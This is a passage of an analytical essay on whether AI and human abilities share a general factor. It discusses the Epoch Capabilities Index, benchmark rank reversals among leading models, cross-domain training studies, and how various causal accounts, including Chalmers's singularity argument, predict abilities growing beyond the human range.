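Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, accepts that models which do better on one benchmark tend to do better on others, so the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can rank them. But he denies that it can measure how much better one model is than another. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis objects that the spacing comes from the S-shaped curve in the formula, and that other curves fit the benchmark scores just as well.

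Suppose three models score 50, 88 and 98 per cent on the same benchmark. On Epoch AI's logistic curve, the gaps in capability between them are almost equal, at 1.99 and 1.90 units. On the cumulative curve of the normal distribution, the gaps are 1.17 and 0.88 units, so the second is a quarter smaller. The order of the models is the same on both curves. Lewis regards this as a fairly minor problem, since the broad trend holds when the curve changes. The ranks of the ECI values have a correlation of about 0.97 with the values themselves.

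Lewis is more concerned that the benchmarks change along with the models. Benchmarks released since 2024 concentrate on mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which suit the newer models that reason at length. These benchmarks also separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. The ECI has risen faster since 2024, and Lewis suggests that the new benchmarks may explain some of this, though he calls the evidence far from conclusive. If he is right, gains in the skills that developers were working on would look like faster general progress.

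A high rank is also weak evidence of what a model can do in practice. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met its standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of the ECI.

### Reversals among the best models

The ranking of the leading models often changes from one benchmark to another. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was far ahead of Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, but behind it on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions.

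| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | 30.16% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 63.6% |

The 62.7 per cent comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the exam scores come from OpenAI's own comparison in *GPT-6 Astra*. The OpenAI announcement also gives Astra 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores differ because the tests used different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games and determines what it can remember between moves. ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model select notes to carry forward.

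The harness, or test setup, can make a model look more specialised than it is. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company was puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, scored so low on two-dimensional puzzle games. Its score tripled when OpenAI let it retain its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. At least some of the apparent lack of skill came from the test setup, which had limited the model's memory.

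The reversals have continued. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first, with 65 points, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which also combines many benchmarks. Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) then placed GPT-6.2 Astra second. Fable led on physics reasoning and factual knowledge, while Astra led on scientific research workflows, building interactive 3D scenes and robotics. Even the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, eight points behind Fable overall, beat it on the robotics test by 78 to 75.

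Human preferences vary in the same way. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report by the Chinese news site IT之家, covers rankings from Arena, a platform where people vote between anonymous answers. In the last full week of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first overall with 1527 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth with 1502. On web page design, Fable was first with 1822 and Carbon fourth with 1769. By the usual formula for such ratings, Carbon would win about 54 per cent of general votes between the two, and Fable about 58 per cent of design votes. The two rankings used different settings of Fable, and neither gap is large.

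Reversals like these do not refute the deep explanation. Even with the strong correlations that Krakauer found among models of the same date, two models swap ranks between benchmarks about a quarter of the time. People also notice reversals more than agreements, and companies choose which comparisons to publish. For example, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, but Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113.

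Successive versions from one developer are more informative. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra gained five points on its overall index but nothing on its index of coding agents. GPT-6.2 Sol gained two points overall and lost three on coding, mainly because it dropped 14 points on one test, where it more often left key facts out of its answers. If one ability governed every task, we would expect coding to have improved too. OpenAI says the new Sol completes demanding work with less output, so its omissions may result from brevity. That would be a trade-off between efficiency and completeness, like those Del Giudice and Crespi describe. But outsiders do not know what OpenAI changed between the versions.

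### Training in one domain and testing in others

Training copies of the same model removes much of this uncertainty. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on mathematics alone. Some copies learned by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to good answers when the model attempts problems. Others learned by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked solutions. The copies trained by reinforcement learning generalised well to other domains, while those trained by fine-tuning often lost general abilities.

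Whether training on mathematics helped or harmed other skills therefore depended on the method. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 publicly available models tuned for reasoning, and most of those that succeeded at mathematics did not transfer their gains to other domains. The first result favours a partly deep explanation, and the second favours the contingent one.

Training on puzzles can also improve a model's mathematics. In *Logic-RL* (2025), Tian Xie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a seven-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 artificial logic puzzles, and it improved on competition mathematics. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) examined reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and logic puzzles, separately and in combination, and found that the domains sometimes helped one another and sometimes conflicted.

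These experiments rule out the purest contingent explanation, in which τ is zero for every pair of skills. They are weaker evidence of a single ability behind all skills. Working step by step and checking the result helps with both logic puzzles and competition mathematics, so the gain may be near transfer. A model might also learn to spend longer on each answer, or to format it as the scoring software expects, and either would raise many scores at once. The losses from imitation show that narrow training can damage other skills, but a developer might avoid them by mixing in other material. All these models were also much smaller than the leading ones.

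Epoch AI proposes finding an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained on and checking whether scores on it correlate with the general dimension. If the contingent explanation is right, models that are better overall should be no better at a skill nobody has worked on. But outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model without knowing its training data. Benchmarks that the best models do badly on also attract attention, and developers may then start training for them. Progress on ARC-AGI-3 is hard to interpret because its games are new to the models, but the benchmark is famous enough that developers may be training for it.

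A developer could avoid both problems by inventing a skill, such as programming in a new language with strange rules, and keeping it out of all training. It would then train one copy of a model further on mathematics, a second on translation and a third on a broad mixture, using the same computing power for each, and leave a fourth without further training. Every copy would see the same short description of the new language before the test. Comparing the first three copies with the fourth would give an estimate of τ. If one general ability underlies all skills, training on mathematics and training on translation should both improve the new skill, in proportion to how much each raised the general factor. If each skill has to be trained separately, neither should help. If training on mathematics improved the new skill and training on translation did not, mathematics and the new skill would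 share something narrower than general ability.

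## What each causal account predicts beyond the human range

Correlations among people can't show whether abilities would keep rising together far above the human level, but a well-known argument about machines depends on this. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at designing machines would design an even better one, and so on. The philosopher David Chalmers defends a version of this argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He points out that people care about such a sequence mainly because of other abilities, such as doing science or making weapons. Those would improve only if they rose along with the ability to design machines.

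### Chalmers's tracking condition

Chalmers restates the argument without assuming that intelligence is a single thing. It needs a self-amplifying capacity G, which means that systems with more of it can create systems with proportionately more of it again. Programming ability is his example. It also needs a link between G and some capacity H that we care about, such as a particular kind of reasoning. G "loosely tracks" H in a class of systems when

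for every level y of H, there is a level x of G such that every system in the class with G above x has H above y

Under loose tracking, H eventually passes any level if G keeps rising, even if H rises slowly. Strict tracking requires that whenever one system has more G than another, its H is higher by at least the same ratio. Suppose H gains one point each time G grows tenfold. G then tracks H loosely but not strictly, since a hundredfold gain in G might raise H only from 5 to 7. If H levelled off at 10 however large G became, G would not track it in either sense.

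A correlation of 0.45 among people does not establish loose tracking, because tracking allows no exceptions above the threshold. If scores follow the bell curve, about one in 15 people who score three standard deviations above average on one test score below average on the other. At ten standard deviations, the exceptions would fall to one in four million, but nobody has scored that high, so this figure assumes that the pattern continues. Chalmers warns that measures that correlate with certain abilities in humans may not do so in artificial systems. He calls the extent of the correlations an open question, though he suspects that there will be enough of them.

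In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines can have general intelligence, but disputes the claim that it would grow quickly for long. Chalmers had supported that claim by arguing that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this example comes from a single moment early in the history of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. He gives no data for this, but if he is right, greater general intelligence does not always bring greater ability to design machines, even among people.

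Thorstad's first objection matters a great deal over many generations of machines. If each generation were 10 per cent better than the last, the 49th would be more than a hundred times better than the starting point. If the gains halved each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, a possibility Chalmers takes seriously, the total improvement would never exceed about 21 per cent.

Even if G did grow without limit, whether H followed would depend on why abilities correlate in the first place.

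### A common cause

If g is a real property that raises every score in proportion to the test's loading, then raising an average person's g by 5 standard deviations would raise their score by 4 standard deviations on a test with a loading of 0.8 and by 2 on a test with a loading of 0.4. Only about one person in 30,000 scores 4 standard deviations above average, but one in 44 scores 2 above. A mind with more g than all but one person in 3.5 million would therefore still have many human rivals on the second test. Raising the score on that test by 5 standard deviations would take a rise of 12.5 in g.

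The prediction also requires the loadings to hold outside the range in which psychologists measured them. In the American study of fifth-graders, the curve for mathematics was

score = 0.84g − 0.12g²

A straight line with the same slope at the average predicts a score of 4.2 for a child with a g of 5, while the curve predicts 1.2. The curve turns downwards once g passes 3.5, which implausibly implies that the cleverest children get worse at arithmetic as g rises. Data from ordinary children can barely distinguish the two formulas, because their predictions differ by only 0.12 for a child one standard deviation from average, compared with 3 for a child with a g of 5.

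It is also unclear which property one would change to raise g. Kovacs and Conway describe the condition of the brain's connecting fibres as a promising candidate, but it explains only about 10 per cent of the variance in g. If the link is causal, improving that condition by five standard deviations would raise g by about 1.6 standard deviations, and scores on the two tests by 1.3 and 0.6.

On this account, G rises and falls with the other abilities only if G is itself their common cause. If a system becomes a better programmer through something specific to programming, its other abilities do not change.

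### Shared elements

In Thomson's sampling model, a test score is the sum of many small elements, so the model's prediction beyond the human range depends on which elements improve. If there are 1,000 elements, and test A uses 640 of them and test B uses 160, the tests have loadings of 0.8 and 0.4 and standard deviations of √640 ≈ 25.3 and √160 ≈ 12.6.

- Improve 158 elements, chosen at random, by one standard deviation each. Test A uses about 101 of them and gains 101/25.3, or 4 standard deviations. Test B uses about 25 and gains 2. A rise of five standard deviations in g would have had exactly the same effect.
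- Improve 101 elements that test A uses and test B does not. Test A again gains 4 standard deviations, but test B gains nothing.

Likewise, a system that acquires new elements will improve at many tasks only if many tasks draw on them. The positive manifold in today's population doesn't show whether the improvement would be broad, because it reflects the elements in which people differ, and an engineer might improve different ones.

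### A shared bottleneck

Process overlap theory predicts that abilities will rise together only up to a point, because a person has to complete both the executive part of an item, such as keeping the goal in mind, and the part specific to its domain.

| Executive part | Specific part | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

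Raising the executive part from 0.50 to 0.99 nearly doubles the score on every test with the same demand. After that, even perfect executive processes would add less than 0.01, because the score on items of this difficulty can't pass 0.90 without better specific skills.

Thorstad describes the same kind of limit in computing. If engineers could make nine-tenths of a program's work instantaneous but could not speed up the rest, the program would run only ten times faster.

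The correlations should weaken as well. In the earlier example, two tests correlated at 0.48 when half the people had an executive chance of 0.9 and half had 0.5. If the specific skills stay the same but the executive chances rise to 0.99 and 0.95, the correlation falls to about 0.005. The positive manifold would disappear from tasks of ordinary difficulty among systems that almost never lose track of a goal.

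An experiment that Kovacs and Conway describe shows a bottleneck easing within the human range. John Duncan and colleagues had people watch two streams of letters and digits while a signal told them which stream to follow. Many ignored the signal, although they could repeat the instruction afterwards. Almost everyone who scored below about 85 on a test of fluid reasoning did this, and almost nobody who scored above 100 did. Harder tasks would bring the bottleneck back, however, so a defender of the theory can argue that very capable systems would again show a positive manifold on problems that are hard for them.

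### Abilities that help one another

Under mutualism, abilities keep rising together even though no general ability causes them to. Suppose two abilities help each other at a strength of 0.3. Raising the first one's independent limit by 1 raises that ability by 1/(1 − 0.09), or 1.10, and the second by 0.3/(1 − 0.09), or 0.33. The model has no ceiling on this effect, because the second ability always settles at its own limit plus 0.3 times the first. The second therefore keeps rising, by 0.3 for each point the first gains, as long as the first one's limit can be raised.

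van der Maas and colleagues proved that growth stays finite only if the largest eigenvalue of M, the table of help between abilities, is below 1. When every ability helps every other equally, that eigenvalue is the strength of the help multiplied by the number of other abilities. It is the fraction of a gain that each round of help passes on. With 16 abilities and a strength of 0.05 it is 15 × 0.05, or 0.75. If every limit rises by 1, each ability gains 1 directly, another 0.75 from the help of the others, then 0.56 and so on, which adds up to 4.

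| Strength of help | Largest eigenvalue | Gain in each other ability when one limit rises by 1 | Gain in every ability when all limits rise by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 4 |
| 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 10 |
| 0.065 | 0.975 | 2.4 | 40 |
| 0.067 | 1.005 | No finite value | No finite value |

If abilities help each other grow, a small increase in the strength of that help can turn modest joint gains into unlimited growth. Adding abilities can do the same. At a strength of 0.05, growth levels off in a system with 20 abilities but continues without limit in one with 21.

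Van der Maas and colleagues call this unbounded growth unrealistic, treat it as a defect of the simple model, and avoid it in their simulations. They also cite later mathematical work on ecosystems, in which adding a tiny amount of random environmental noise to such a model prevented unbounded growth. A developer could keep raising the limits of a machine's abilities, but nobody has measured how strongly those abilities help one another while the machine trains. The training trials suggest that the help is weak in adult humans.

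### Paying for each ability separately

If the contingent explanation of AI progress is right, skills grow together only as long as developers keep investing in all of them. Suppose a developer works on 20 skills, and the level of each equals the square root of what the developer spends on it. If the developer spends one unit on each, every skill has a level of 1.

Doubling all the skills takes a budget of 80 units instead of 20. If the budget stays at 20, doubling one skill takes 4 units and leaves 16 for the other 19, which each fall from 1 to 0.92. Raising that skill to 4 takes 16 units, and the others fall to 0.46. The trade-off is therefore easy to miss when one skill improves moderately, but severe when it improves a lot.

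Each step may also cost more than the last. Thorstad cites an estimate that semiconductor research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years because companies and governments spent far more on research. If each skill became more expensive to improve in the same way, a steadily growing budget would buy smaller and smaller joint gains.

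### The predictions side by side

| Account | Do abilities rise together beyond the human range? | What would stop them? | What would count against the account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Yes, in proportion to their loadings, if someone raises the cause itself | The cause reaches its own limit, or loadings shrink as something else begins to limit performance | Raising the supposed cause improves some tests far out of proportion to their loadings |
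| Sampling | Only if the elements that improve serve many tests | Improvement moves to elements that serve few tests | Tests that share many elements fail to improve together when those elements do |
| Process overlap | Yes, until executive processes no longer limit performance | Specific skills become the limit | Correlations stay strong on tasks where nobody makes executive errors |
| Mutualism | Yes, if help between abilities continues | Limits stop rising, or the help runs out | A lasting gain in one ability brings no later gain in any other |
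| Separate investment | Only while someone pays for each ability | The budget stops growing, or costs outrun it | A skill that nobody worked on improves as much as the others |

Psychologists would find most of the last column hard to test, since they can't raise a supposed common cause directly or list a test's elements. Mutualism and separate investment are easier to test, because a training study can raise one ability, check that the gain lasts and test the others for several years, and an AI developer can leave a skill out of training. Both kinds of study can distinguish the accounts within the human range, although the results might not hold outside it.

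### Extrapolating from genes

Another argument for joint growth involves changing only which gene variants humans carry. The physicist Stephen Hsu set it out in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) and, for general readers, in Nautilus' *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*. In an extract in Hot Air's *Super-intelligent humans are coming* (2016), he reasons that if only a few genes controlled cognitive ability, each variant should change IQ by about 15 points. The largest effect researchers had found was less than one point. He infers that at least thousands of variants, perhaps 10,000, each raise or lower ability slightly. In a passage that the Lifeboat Foundation quotes, he estimates the room for improvement at "very roughly, about 100 standard deviations", or an IQ of over 1,000.

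A simplified calculation gives the same figure. If each of the 10,000 variants is a coin toss between a favourable and an unfavourable version, the average person has 5,000 favourable versions, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.25), or 50. Someone with all 10,000 would have 5,000 more than average, which is 100 standard deviations.

The biologist P. Z. Myers, in *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (Freethought Blogs, 2016), disputes the assumption that more genetic changes must keep raising intelligence. He adds that Hsu has no idea what an IQ of 1,000 means. The second point is sound, because an IQ score describes a person's standing among other people. On the bell curve, only one person in 780 billion would have an IQ of 205 or higher, and far fewer people than that have ever lived. "A hundred standard deviations" therefore refers to a number of gene variants and not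 to any known level of ability.

The first point applies even more strongly to the coin-toss model. People three standard deviations above average have 5,150 favourable versions, and people three below have 4,850. Nearly everyone falls within this band, which covers 3 per cent of the possible range, so evidence that effects add up within it is only weak evidence that they add up outside it. For instance, if some variants each made the brain slightly larger, their effects would add up only until the baby's head no longer fitted through the pelvis.

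The positive genetic correlations among abilities make joint growth plausible at first, but a trade-off could still limit later gains. Suppose that 1,000 variants affect two abilities equally strongly. If 765 push both abilities in the same direction and 235 push them in opposite directions, the genetic correlation is (765 − 235)/1,000, or 0.53, the average in UK Biobank. Switching the 765 to their favourable versions would raise both abilities. After that, only the 235 would remain, and each gain in one ability would bring an equal loss in the other. Nobody knows how the real variants divide, but a correlation of 0.53 is compatible with this split.

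Existing methods would allow much smaller gains. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation could test several embryos and choose the one with the most favourable variants. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on the state of the science in 2016 and 2017, puts the upper bound at 9 IQ points for the best of ten embryos. It estimates that common variants explain about a third of the variance in IQ, which is 225 in total. Embryos of the same parents have half of that third, or about 37.5, so their standard deviation is about 6 points, and the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the available predictor explained only 5 per cent of the variance, the gain would be less than 4 points.

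Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, expected embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. They thought large effects could build up over several generations, and that making eggs and sperm from stem cells could amplify them. A gain of a few IQ points keeps a child well inside the range where the correlations hold, so it would not test whether they hold beyond the human range.

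### Systems built differently

Machines raise a further problem, because the correlations between abilities in people depend on which limits people happen to have. Kovacs and Conway illustrate this with a puzzle that requires telling red, green and yellow triangles apart. Colour vision contributes nothing to differences in score among people who all see colours well, but completely colour-blind people have to guess among three answers even if they work out the rest of the pattern.

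Repeating a list of digits backwards is a useful test for people, but any computer can reverse a million digits without an error, so the test would not measure how capable a machine is. Conversely, a machine might be held back by a lack of something that all humans have, and its scores on many tests might then rise and fall with how much of it the machine has.

Kovacs and Conway also point out that the general factor exists only because people differ. The last survivor of a meteor strike would still have abilities and limits but not g. If someone builds a single machine unlike any other, there is no population from which to calculate its loadings, and human loadings may not apply to it.

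Chalmers replies to such worries that the abilities need to rise together only in some type of system that we could go on improving. This makes his condition easier to meet but harder to check, because we would have to know the type in advance. "Machines that learn" is too broad, since it includes AlphaGo, which plays only Go. Language models are a better candidate, but developers have worked on many of their skills at once, which may be why those skills improved together.

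His other reply is that G need only track the capacity to create systems that have H. A machine that designs superbly but translates badly could build a separate translator. This is a good answer to the objection that one mind can't excel at everything, because no single mind has to. But the machine would then have to devote time and computing power to each new ability, rather than gaining them all through general growth. It would also need some way to tell a good translation from a bad one, and better design skills alone might not supply that.
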